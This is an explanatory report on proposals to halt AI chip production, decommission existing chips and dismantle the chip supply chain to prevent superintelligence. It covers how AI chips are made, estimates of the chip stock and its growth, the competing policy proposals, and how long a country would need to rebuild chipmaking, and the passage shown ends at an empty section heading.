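# Halting AI chip production and dismantling the chip supply chain: the case for it and the AI uses it would give up

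## AI chips, how they are made and what they are used for

An AI chip is a computer processor specialised for training or running AI models. A handful of companies make nearly all AI chips, and most of the chips are in data centres, which are warehouse-sized buildings full of computers. Some people who want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, propose that governments stop the production of these chips. Some would also retire existing chips and dismantle the factories that make them and the companies that supply the factories' tools. They focus on chips because the other ingredients of AI are much harder to control, since methods spread through research papers and a finished model fits on a few disks.

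### Why some people want to stop AI

The worry is that people might be unable to correct or switch off a superintelligence, an AI system that could outthink them at everything. Developers do not write out an AI model's behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the model does well on its training tasks, and nobody can yet use those numbers to predict what it will do in every new situation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the likely result of building a superintelligence is human extinction. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay on the book's website, they and their colleagues argue that preventing superintelligence requires stopping AI research and development altogether, because nobody knows at what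 level of ability the danger begins.

Progress in 2026 has made the question feel less remote. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, with no human input. The testers could not repeat this with Chrome. The article also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record in November on a combined index of AI capabilities, above the earlier trend. These results are evidence of what AI can do and how fast it is improving, but neither shows a system escaping human control, and many experts dispute that this will happen. The AI scientist Yann LeCun has long called such fears overblown. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly enough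 for ordinary safety measures to keep up. Proposals to stop chip production assume that the danger is real, so someone who rejects that assumption has little reason to support them.

### What sets an AI chip apart

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. To run it, a computer multiplies the weights by numbers representing the input, adds up the results, and repeats the process with the output. Most of the multiplications within a step are independent, so a machine can do thousands of them at once. The main processor in a phone or laptop has a few powerful cores that work through varied instructions in order, while an AI chip devotes much of its area to small arithmetic units that all do the same simple operation. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can perform about two quadrillion low-precision operations a second. If Anyone Builds It estimates that AI chips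 typically outperform consumer processors at AI work by a factor of tens to thousands.

The arithmetic units in an AI chip sit idle unless the model's weights reach them in time, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked in layers and mounted right beside the processor. Most consumer chips lack HBM, so inspectors can use it to help tell the two kinds apart. According to the notes to a draft treaty published on If Anyone Builds It, today's AI chips are recognisable by their large amounts of HBM and their circuits for multiplying grids of numbers. The notes add that this description may become outdated as designs change.

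AI chips also differ from other chips in size and cost. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a running microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. The H100 sold for about $34,000 at release. The distinction between AI chips and other chips is not perfectly clear, because many AI chips descend from the graphics processors in gaming computers, and a good gaming card can still run a small AI model.

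### Training and inference

Training is the computation that creates or improves a model. The developer feeds the model examples, measures how far its output misses the target, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this for a leading model occupies many chips for months; *If Anyone Builds It* put the number of chips at more than 100,000 in 2025. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank IAPS, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 40% of the growth in training runs came from using more chips and about 27% from better chips. Longer runs account for the rest.

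Inference is running a trained model to answer a question or do a task. The weights stay fixed, and one answer needs far less hardware than training did. Chatbots use inference for every reply, and AI agents use it throughout the hours they spend writing code, so the total computation grows with the number of users and the amount of work they give the models.

The same chips can be used for both training and inference. If a government removes chips to prevent training, it also loses inference, and any chips it keeps for inference could be used for training. Most of the disagreement over how to halt AI starts from this fact.

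### From design to data centre

The supply chain begins with chip design, which Nvidia leads. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the computing power in use. Analysts compare different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work. By that measure, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million in the last quarter of 2025, Google 976,000 and Huawei 132,000, out of roughly 4.5 million in all, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

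Most companies that design AI chips don't own a factory. They send their designs to a fab, a plant that builds up circuits on discs of silicon layer by layer over several months. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. In an EUV machine, a laser vaporises droplets of molten tin, and the hot vapour gives off light of very short wavelength. Mirrors carry that light from a patterned plate to the silicon, where it prints features smaller than a virus. The machine uses mirrors because ordinary lenses would absorb the light, and only the German firm Zeiss supplies mirrors that are smooth enough. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines, each of which is about the size of a school bus and costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

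ASML's most important customer is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all the AI chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. Most of its fabs are in Taiwan, though it is also building in Arizona, Japan and Germany. According to the treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It, TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and two or three plants probably handle the process behind most AI chips. AI accounts for about a third of TSMC's revenue, as Morgan reported in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (2026), and phones and other products bring in much of the rest.

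Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States both have EUV machines and can print circuits nearly as fine as TSMC's, but they have won very little of the AI business. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is further behind. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC prints advanced chips with an older kind of machine, at a fineness that TSMC reached between about 2018 and 2020. Huawei's AI chips reflect this gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold roughly 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025, while by Voronoi's numbers it had about 3% of the computing power shipped at the end of that year, which suggests that a Huawei chip does around half the work of the average AI chip.

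Three firms make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. HBM is the most expensive part of an AI chip, and Epoch AI judged that it was perhaps the tightest limit on output in late 2025. The shortage has lasted. Nvidia warned investors about memory supplies again in August 2026, on the day it announced that quarterly data-centre revenue had more than doubled to $89 billion (Global News, *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B*, 2026).

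The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC, which joins them to the processor in a single package. Firms such as Foxconn then mount the packages in servers, and cloud and AI companies install these in data centres with their own cooling and heavy power lines. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to about 300,000 the following June. China's sites are much smaller. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

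So a ban would have few places to cover. One company makes the EUV machines, another does nearly all the fabrication outside China, and three supply most of the memory. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to copy the supply chain.

### How many chips there are, and how fast the number grows

Designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that their total computing power was also about 20 million H100-equivalents, because the many weaker chips and the newer, stronger ones happen to balance out. Some of that capacity was not yet running, since chips take months to install, and Epoch AI thinks the working total at that date could have been 16 million or even 12 million.

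Sales of new chips are large relative to this stock. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The stock has grown at a similar rate, 2.6-fold in a year according to a November 2026 report by Epoch AI. At that rate, the 12 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2025 would have grown to about 31 million by mid-2026. Adding up quarterly sales gives a similar total. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year from 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, the first half of 2026 added almost 13 million, bringing the total to about 33 million.

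These numbers are rough because chip companies publish few exact sales figures, and most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The unit also measures theoretical arithmetic performance and leaves out memory speed, which matters a great deal for inference. On a measure that includes memory and the links between chips, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year.

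Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. China's share is the hardest to estimate because smugglers brought in part of it. Epoch AI's central estimate is that they brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of all the computing power in the country, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

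The effect of a production halt depends on how large new production is relative to the existing stock. If governments banned the making of new cars, the number on the road would barely change after a year, because one year's sales are a small fraction of the cars already in use. The stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, so the next year's additions are one and a half times everything built before. Had production stopped in mid-2026, the world would have had about 31 million H100-equivalents a year later, instead of the roughly 78 million it was heading for. That is 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. The share falls to 16% after two years and about 6% after three.

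The result depends on growth continuing, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. Even if additions stopped growing and stayed at about 7 million a quarter, roughly the mid-2026 pace, a halt would leave the world with about half the computing power it would otherwise have had after one year, and about a quarter after three years.

All of those percentages compare the stock of chips after a halt with the larger stock that would have existed without one. On the day of the halt, everyone would keep the chips they already had. Thirty-one million H100-equivalents would fill about 300 clusters of 100,000, the scale at which developers trained leading models in 2025. Fast growth also means that delay would make a halt less effective, since waiting one more year would leave two and a half times as much hardware in place.

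Without new production, the stock of AI chips would shrink as chips failed and could not be replaced. AI chips last several years, though Epoch AI notes that the exact figure is controversial. A working fab can keep producing chips for many years, so the treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It recommend tighter limits on the sale of chipmaking equipment than on the sale of chips. A particular concern in the notes is that a country could join a treaty, build up its own supply chain while a member, and then leave.

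## What a production halt and a dismantling would each involve

Governments that wanted to shut down the AI chip industry could stop production of new AI chips, take existing ones out of use, dismantle the fabs and toolmakers needed to produce them, and prevent anyone from rebuilding. Each of these measures would leave something different in place, and people who call for a shutdown do not all want the same ones.

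### The four measures

A production halt is a ban on making new AI chips. Fabs would stay open and could switch to chips for phones, cars and laptops. Owners of AI chips could keep using them, so chatbots would keep running and developers could keep training models of the size they train today. A halt would also be quick to undo, because a fab that had only switched to other chips could probably deliver AI chips again within a year.

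Decommissioning deals with the chips that already exist. It can mean switching them off, which an owner can reverse in minutes, or shredding them, which is permanent. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, describes the first form, in which states power off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states check. The paper treats this as a last resort for states that do not trust the available monitoring, because it ends the economic benefits of inference. Decommissioning would achieve little while the fabs kept running, since at the mid-2026 pace they could replace the whole stock in about fourteen months.

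Dismantling removes the ability to make AI chips. It covers the fabs, the EUV machines inside them, the companies that build those machines, and the teams who know how to run everything. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who advocates dismantling, argues that no single TSMC employee knows how to make an advanced chip and that only the company as a team can. He thinks this is why Chinese industrial espionage has not worked here, though it has in other industries. On its own, dismantling leaves every existing AI chip running until it wears out. It also ends the supply of whatever else the same fabs make.

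PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* reports that EUV machines have remote kill switches, mostly in case someone invades Taiwan, and concludes that in some ways the pause button already exists. But a disabled machine would still be in the factory, and ASML would still know how to repair it and build more. Using the switches would therefore amount to a production halt, which would extend beyond AI chips because the same machines print phone chips.

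To prevent a rebuild, governments would have to watch for new fabs and control the sale of chipmaking tools for as long as they wanted the ban to last. Krueger thinks they might also have to monitor former industry workers in case some start making chips in secret, but says this would not require anything approaching mass surveillance.

To leave a country that broke the ban with neither chips nor fabs, governments would have to both dismantle the supply chain and decommission existing chips. Dismantling alone would leave the country with its old chips, and decommissioning alone would leave it with its fabs.

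### Policies that sound similar

Export controls restrict who may buy chips or chipmaking machines, but they need not reduce the world's supply, because a chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China can go to a buyer elsewhere. Their purpose can even be opposite to that of a halt. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* describes the thinking behind the American rules of 2023 and January 2025. The idea was that if the United States could delay China for a few years, American firms would reach superintelligence first and give the country a permanent advantage. That does little for someone who wants nobody to build superintelligence. The laws behind export controls could still be useful for a halt, because the Dutch government already requires permits for exports of EUV machines.

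A cap on training runs limits how people may use chips but leaves the chips in place. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restricting training, restricting inference and limiting access to chips as separate abilities that governments might need. *Keep the Future Human* gives example limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP a second for running one. The US government would ask every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop any new training run that might exceed the limit. At their rated speed, 100,000 H100s would take about two months to reach the training limit, though longer in practice, and about 50,000 would reach the inference limit. If the government lifted the cap, or a company ignored it, the same clusters could start a larger run that day.

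Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has called for a moratorium on building data centres. That would slow the installation of chips in the United States, but fabs could keep making them and companies could install them in existing buildings or abroad. Sanders's stated reasons in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* also extend beyond superintelligence to lost jobs, the growing wealth of a few billionaires, and teenagers who befriend chatbots. Some in Congress oppose even a moratorium. Liccardo (2026), in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation*, argues that no amount of regulation will stop AI development and that slowing down would let China write the rules. Sanders went further in September 2026, when he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

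### An earlier version of the idea

The idea of steering technology by regulating chip factories predates the current AI boom. In the early 2010s, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked in *Slowing Moore's Law* whether such regulation could delay whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer. Moore's law is the long-running trend of chips holding more transistors and computing getting cheaper. Emulation would need enormous computing power, whereas AI designed from scratch might need much less if somebody found efficient methods. Slower hardware would therefore make it more likely that AI came first, which is the outcome today's advocates of a halt want to prevent. Gwern did not recommend the policy and wrote that making the case for it would take a much stronger argument. Gwern also mentions an earlier informal proposal by Berglas, made between 2009 and 2012.

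The lasting part of the essay is its distinction between two ways of stopping progress in chips. If all research ended but the fabs stayed, engineers could still make existing methods somewhat more efficient, and prices would fall a little further before improvement leveled off. New knowledge from continued research would be useless without the fabs, because people could make chips only by hand in small batches, and every added complication would make a batch more expensive.

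Limiting AI computing power soon would require restricting chip production, because a ban on chip research would matter mainly in the longer term. If research had ended in mid-2026 and the fabs had kept working at the same pace, they would have added about 28 million H100-equivalents in the following year, nearly doubling the world's stock. Epoch AI also estimates that larger numbers of chips have contributed more to the growth in training runs than better chips have.

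Gwern also argued that the long run of Moore's law is little evidence of how it would fare against determined opposition, because nobody had seriously tried to stop it in more than 60 years. Governments had subsidised chip research, and the countries doing it had been unusually peaceful. Gwern cited Ming China, which gave up its great sea expeditions, and Tokugawa Japan, which suppressed firearms, as states that did turn away from a technology. Both are weak parallels for a worldwide ban, since each was one government's decision about its own country. Gwern also warned that more expensive processors would hurt poor countries and the makers of small embedded chips, and that slower economic growth leads to more deaths.

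### Who proposes what

Krueger has made the fullest case for removing AI hardware, as a way to enforce an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Krueger (2026) called such a ban the main action needed to reduce the risk of human extinction. Krueger's essay *AI is not inevitable*, which announced a nonprofit called Evitable, proposed getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. An opinion article in *USA Today* in January 2026 brought the argument to a wider audience. According to AllMind's summary, *No, AI isn't inevitable. We should stop it while we can*, the article asked governments to end the production of advanced AI chips, with TSMC and ASML as the critical companies, to ban or restrict data-centre construction, and to negotiate international agreements that year.

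By April 2026 Krueger was calling the plan "systematically dismantle the compute supply chain" and had a version that included all four measures. Countries would agree to it by treaty and check on one another. Governments would buy out and compensate the companies, and would pay people who handed in unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. Programmes to stop anyone from resuming the work would follow. Krueger thinks an agreement between the United States and China might lead other countries to join, and sees the United States as the main obstacle because it is so far ahead and racing so hard.

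Krueger's newest proposal, the "hardwired pause", would keep some fabs working. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, argues that a moratorium on data centres is not enough and that governments need to target the chips. Under the proposal, which Krueger developed with a team of 26 researchers, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train models and would build inference-only chips, which can only run approved models. These would also replace the AI chips now in use. Thieves or smugglers could not use them to build more capable AI, and the public would keep much of what it uses AI for. Krueger says governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips.

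That plan stops one kind of production and retires the existing stock, but it is incompatible with a full dismantling because someone has to make the new chips. If the ban failed, whichever country controlled the fabs would still have working plants and experienced teams. Krueger has accepted that weakness in order to keep inference, which the public would have lost under the April plan.

Itay Knaan Harpaz, a technology executive, asks for a production halt alone. *We need a hardware moratorium now* (Knaan Harpaz, 2026) proposes a full stop to making and selling new AI accelerators "destined for datacenter training clusters", enforced through controls on EUV exports and agreements with fabs. Existing chips would keep serving current users. Knaan Harpaz argues that freely downloadable models catch up with the leading ones within months and make any company's safety work pointless, since anybody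 can strip out the safeguards. A limit on hardware would hold back the people who train such models as well as the leading companies. Knaan Harpaz admits that the existing stock of chips might be enough for a dangerous training run and calls the halt necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that stopping production would be simple, but it isn't their first choice. Their draft treaty, set out at length in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is a monitored halt: factories keep making AI chips, people keep using them for existing AI services, and inspectors make sure that nobody uses them for forbidden training. The treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It mention a ban on all new AI chips only as an alternative in case monitoring production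 and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. Under a ban, fewer chips could be diverted, but the world would lose any harmless uses of the chips that weren't made. The notes add that inspectors would still have to visit the fabs to check that they had closed or made only other kinds of chips.

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, governments would first halt production only at fabs they cannot track, and would stop all new AI chips in the worst case. The paper describes this as feasible because the supply chain is so concentrated. For both MIRI and this survey, a production halt is the fallback if tracking fails. Knaan Harpaz, who believes that tracking the use of chips will fail, starts with the halt.

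The most drastic versions come from readers of *AI 2040*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about how governments might slow AI. One reader suggested that China and America's allies destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the fabs, the best EUV machines and the equipment for building them, and then disperse the teams so that their shared knowledge disappears. Another proposed ending production of both EUV machines and deep-ultraviolet machines, the older kind that SMIC uses, and then shutting down those already installed. This reader wanted to return chipmaking to roughly its 2005 level, and acknowledged that doing so would affect all computers and be much harder politically than a ban on AI alone.

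Removing all deep-ultraviolet machines would take the industry back further than the second reader's date of 2005, because chipmakers were already using them in the 1990s. To return to 2005, governments would have to keep the early deep-ultraviolet machines and remove the later ones, which shine light through a film of water to print finer lines. The plan to destroy EUV machines would not set the industry back far enough if it spared older production lines. SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips without EUV, so chipmakers could still produce AI chips of that quality.

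### Hard cases

Each of these plans needs a rule for distinguishing AI hardware from other hardware. The clearest one available uses a pair of features from MIRI's treaty notes: plenty of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and circuits for multiplying grids of numbers. An H100 has both, while many other devices have only one.

Gaming graphics cards are the most familiar example. Nvidia's have the multiplication circuits but use ordinary graphics memory, so a rule covering only chips with both features would exempt them. A rule based on speed might still cover some of them. When the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023, Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card was fast enough to fall under them, and Nvidia brought out a slower version for China. Knaan Harpaz's wording would exempt a card intended for home gaming but ban the same card if it were intended for a training cluster. That is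 sensible as a statement of purpose, but a chip manufacturer cannot know where a card will end up, and an owner can move it later.

Phones are an easier case. MIRI's notes describe phone chips as easy to distinguish from AI chips, even when the same process makes both. Most new phones have a small block of circuits for AI, which Apple rated at 35 trillion operations a second in its best iPhones of 2023. That is less than a fiftieth of an H100's speed, and phones have no HBM. Krueger expects a dismantling to do little harm to phones and laptops because they have not improved much in recent years. Their quality may not suffer much, but people would also need replacements. Krueger's April essay does not make clear which fabs would produce them, and a reader asked whether the plan would close TSMC entirely.

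The computer in a driverless car is harder to classify than either. Nvidia advertises its Drive Thor car computer at about 1,000 trillion operations a second, within a factor of a few of an H100, but it has no HBM. It counts as an ordinary chip under MIRI's test, though it might not under a test based on speed. None of the proposals has a rule for cars. A production halt that covered car computers would leave existing driverless cars on the road but stop makers from adding more. An inference-only chip might suit a car well until the carmaker wanted to improve the driving software.

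Weather forecasters use some of the same hardware as AI companies. Many newer supercomputers run on Nvidia's data-centre chips, and their owners could also train AI models on them. Japan's Fugaku, which researchers have used to forecast heavy rain, shows that HBM alone is a poor test for AI chips, because its general-purpose processors have HBM but lack the special multiplication circuits. Knaan Harpaz says a halt would disrupt weather modelling, medical imaging and other scientific computing. Yet the proposal's wording would allow chips for weather centres, since they are not destined for training clusters. Harpaz does not say in the post whether to ban such chips and accept the harm, or exempt them and trust the weather centres not to train AI models on them. The *AI 2040* reader who wanted to return to 2005 suggested moving existing AI chips to scientific simulation, which would leave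 thousands of them in working order.

Inference-only chips are another hard case, because an inspector could mistake them for ordinary chips. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) describes one already made by Taalas, a start-up that AMD agreed to buy in August 2026. The model's weights are built permanently into the silicon, so they never have to travel from memory and the chip needs no HBM. Running a small model from Meta, it produces almost 17,000 tokens (word fragments) a second on about 200 watts. Its owner can make small adjustments, but a different model needs a new chip. The chip cannot train anything, which is an advantage for Krueger's purposes. However, each newly approved model would require another round of production, and inspectors would have to examine the designs a fab prints as well as the parts attached to the chips.

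The difference between a halt and a dismantling is clearest at a fab that makes both phone chips and AI chips. Under a halt, the fab could keep running while inspectors checked that it made only permitted designs. A halt could also target later steps in production. Closing the lines where TSMC joins processors to HBM would stop most of today's AI chips without affecting phone chips, though it would not stop chips like Taalas's, which don't use HBM. A dismantling would end production of both phone chips and AI chips at the fab, because the same building and machines print both.

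The older the technology a dismantling covers, the more fabs it would include. MIRI's draft treaty restricts chipmaking technology from the 28-nanometre generation onward, though MIRI wants that equipment overseen rather than destroyed. Chips of that generation went into mass production around 2011 and are still used in cars and household electronics. Krueger writes of reversing about a decade of progress in AI hardware but gives no cut-off date or list of machines. Krueger adds that governments might have to include more technology, and that this gets harder the further back they go. Reversing a decade of progress would leave the 28-nanometre fabs open but close the plants that now make the processors for most new phones and laptops.

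The broadest measure anyone has raised is closing the quartz mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina. The mines supply very pure quartz for the crucibles in which makers of chips and solar cells melt silicon. Krueger says governments could easily shut the mines down, and describes them as the source of most of the silicon in chips, though that silicon mostly comes from elsewhere. Closing them would strain the supply of solar panels and of every kind of chip, from AI processors to the controllers in washing machines. It would not affect existing AI chips, and a government that wanted only to stop production of new ones could do so at TSMC's packaging plants instead.

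## How long it would take to rebuild the supply chain

A ban that only closed TSMC's packaging plants would be easy to reverse, because the company could reopen them. Advocates of dismantling the whole supply chain want a ban that would still cause a delay after it failed. They care most about rebuild time, which is how long a country that left or broke the ban would need to regain enough chips to develop dangerous AI. Arms-control writers call this breakout time.

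### The argument

The argument for dismantling the chip supply chain assumes that developing dangerous AI takes a large number of advanced chips, and that very few countries could copy the supply chain that makes them. On this argument, a country with neither the chips nor the supply chain would need years to get them, and in that time other governments could find out and step in. Hidden chips, better algorithms or poor monitoring would weaken the argument. The claims about the supply chain can be tested against the history of chipmaking.

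MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if governments decommissioned AI chips and their supply chain, it "might take a decade or more" for a country to build what it needed to create superintelligence. The estimate is part of a reply to the objection that the paper's proposed treaty lets AI chips go on existing, so a country that broke it might build superintelligence before anyone could react. MIRI's researchers still preferred to keep the chips, because they expect strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty to be enough.

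A country that had kept its chips could finish a large training run within months, without rebuilding anything. So the case for dismantling the supply chain depends on whether rebuilding it would really take a decade.

### How long EUV took the first time

The hardest part of the supply chain to replace is probably the EUV machine. The forecasting group AI Futures Project traces its history in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. After basic research in the 1980s, commercial development began in 1997 with a consortium that ASML joined two years later. ASML shipped demonstration machines between 2006 and 2008, a full prototype in 2010, and its first machine for high-volume production in 2017. TSMC began making 5-nanometre chips with EUV in 2020, 23 years after the consortium started. (Chipmakers name each generation of their processes in nanometres, and smaller numbers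 are newer.)

ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and the company relies on about 5,100 suppliers. TSMC, Intel and Samsung bought shares in ASML to keep the work going. Canon and Nikon, the Japanese firms that competed with ASML in earlier generations of lithography machines, never brought an EUV machine to market.

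Ten of the 23 years came after the 2010 prototype. By then ASML could print patterns with EUV light, but the machine was too slow and broke down too often for a chipmaker to make money from it. A country reported to have a working prototype could therefore still be a decade from useful output.

### How long a new fab takes

A fab takes less time to build than that if ASML and the other suppliers are ready to deliver. TSMC announced its first advanced fab in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. It used a process it had already mastered in Taiwan and flew in engineers who knew that process.

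New chipmakers are slower. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido. Japan's government has given it $15 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). Rapidus was able to buy EUV machines from ASML and learn the process from IBM, and it started a pilot line in April 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). Even with this money and equipment, Rapidus has trouble combining its working transistors into the memory cells that every processor needs, according to Shilov's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026).

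In December 2026 Rapidus postponed its chips for AI data centres to the fiscal year that starts in April 2028, or later. 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to customers who wanted more from AI chips than Rapidus had planned for. Simpler chips are still due in late 2027 or early 2028. Rapidus will have needed at least six years to make an AI chip, even with every supplier in the world available to it. Part of its difficulty is commercial. James reported in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026) that no customer had yet committed to buying in volume. A government rebuilding the supply chain in a hurry would not have to win customers.

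### China's attempt

China's attempt to build the supply chain without ASML's cooperation is the best available test of the decade estimate. Its engineers completed an EUV prototype in early 2025, and Asia Times reports that former ASML engineers helped build it. The government wants the machine to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 is more realistic.

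Outside forecasters are more cautious. According to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), analysts at the bank UBS think China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within ten years. They place it about where ASML stood in 2004. The AI Futures Project expects commercial production with Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s. It matched China's prototype to ASML's demonstration machines and added the 12 to 14 years ASML then needed to reach commercial production. Under either forecast, a prototype could still make a working chip in 2030, before commercial production begins.

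In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source that produces 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML had reached about 250 watts before chipmakers put its machines into mass production. Langdao Silex promises a commercial version in three to five years. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggested that such announcements may be meant to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless.

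China is further along with immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that works through a film of water. A state-owned company in Shanghai has begun making them and plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024. The Chinese machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's. UBS expects them to reach high-volume production in two to five years. The AI Futures Project does not expect versions good enough for 7-nanometre chips to be in large-scale use until the mid-2030s.

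The DUV machines matter because SMIC already uses ones it bought from ASML to make Huawei's AI chips. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* puts China three to five years behind TSMC in processors and three to four years behind the leaders in memory. SMIC's newest process works for phone chips, but TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that it will not be viable for AI chips, which are much larger and therefore more likely to contain a defect. Huawei, however, announced a new chip design in May 2026 that it says could match 1.4-nanometre chips. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) notes that success would defy the industry's consensus that such chips require EUV.

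Even at its late-2025 rate of output, Huawei could supply a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in about ten weeks, which would be a problem for a ban. Some of the chips it shipped then probably contained stockpiled foreign parts. Still, destroying every EUV machine but sparing the immersion DUV machines would delay large-scale AI chip production by far less than a decade.

### Rebuilding is easier than inventing

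A country that rebuilt EUV would already know what works, which ASML had to discover, and could read decades of published research on it. For example, it would not need to repeat ASML's attempt to use xenon as the fuel for the light source before settling on tin. China's prototype followed six years of government effort, according to a Reuters report posted on SemiWiki. The industry took nine to eleven years to get from the 1997 consortium to ASML's comparable demonstration machines, so by that measure copying the technology has taken a little over half as long as inventing it.

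China, however, had advantages that a country rebuilding after a worldwide dismantling would lack. Its engineers salvaged parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, through intermediaries that hid the buyer. They can also take imported DUV machines apart to see how they work. If governments had destroyed the machines and closed the suppliers, little would be left to salvage. A country starting from nothing would also have to recreate firms like Zeiss and Trumpf, which were world leaders in optics and lasers before work on EUV began. A single gap in the supply chain is enough to hold up everything else. For example, Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the country's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the silicon, even for some older DUV machines.

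Losing the people would matter as much as losing the parts. Sources in China's EUV project said that the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without the knowledge of former ASML employees. The engineers who build the machines also develop much of this knowledge together with the engineers who run them, and TSMC's head of EUV described ASML and TSMC as "one team". Gwern points to the experience curve, the common finding that factories make things better and more cheaply as they make more of them. A country that rebuilt a dismantled industry would start again with little of that experience.

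The United States lost the knowledge needed to make Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, after it stopped production in 1989. When the government wanted more in 2000, the old plant had closed, few of the expert staff remained, and the staff had kept few records of the process. Engineers did not manage to make it again until about 2008, partly because the original process had relied on an impurity that nobody had known was important. Much more has been published about EUV lithography, but it depends on many materials and parts, while Fogbank was a single material.

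The rebuild time would depend on who broke the ban and when. In the first few years, the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and Taiwan would have thousands of former chip supply chain employees to rehire. In the United States, for example, Cymer, which ASML bought in 2013, developed the light source for EUV machines in San Diego. A country without such a workforce would take longer, and after twenty years most experienced engineers everywhere would have retired.

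### Whether AI would speed it up

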